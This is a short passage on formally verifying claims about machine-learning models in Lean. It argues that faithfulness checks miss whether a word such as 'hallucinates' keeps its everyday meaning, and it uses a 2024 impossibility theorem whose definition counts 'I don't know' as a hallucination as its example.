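Tests of faithfulness check whether the Lean statement matches the paper's sentence, and they are improving. They do not check whether the paper's sentence matches the real model. TorchLean addresses part of this problem by running the same network that the proof describes, and measurements like Gokden's can test an assumption on particular models. Neither method determines whether a word such as "hallucinates" has kept its meaning.

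A 2024 paper proves that every computable model hallucinates. A Lean version of the theorem would pass every test. Any computable model would satisfy its hypotheses, back-translation would recover the paper's definition of hallucination, and altering the statement would reveal no fault. But that definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, so the Lean version would too.

An earlier page of the textbook settles the meaning of a symbol like $\mathbf F$, but no such page exists for "learns from its prompt" or "generalises". PaperFormalizer asks the author, whose answer can establish which definition the theorem was supposed to use, but not whether other people mean the same thing by the word.
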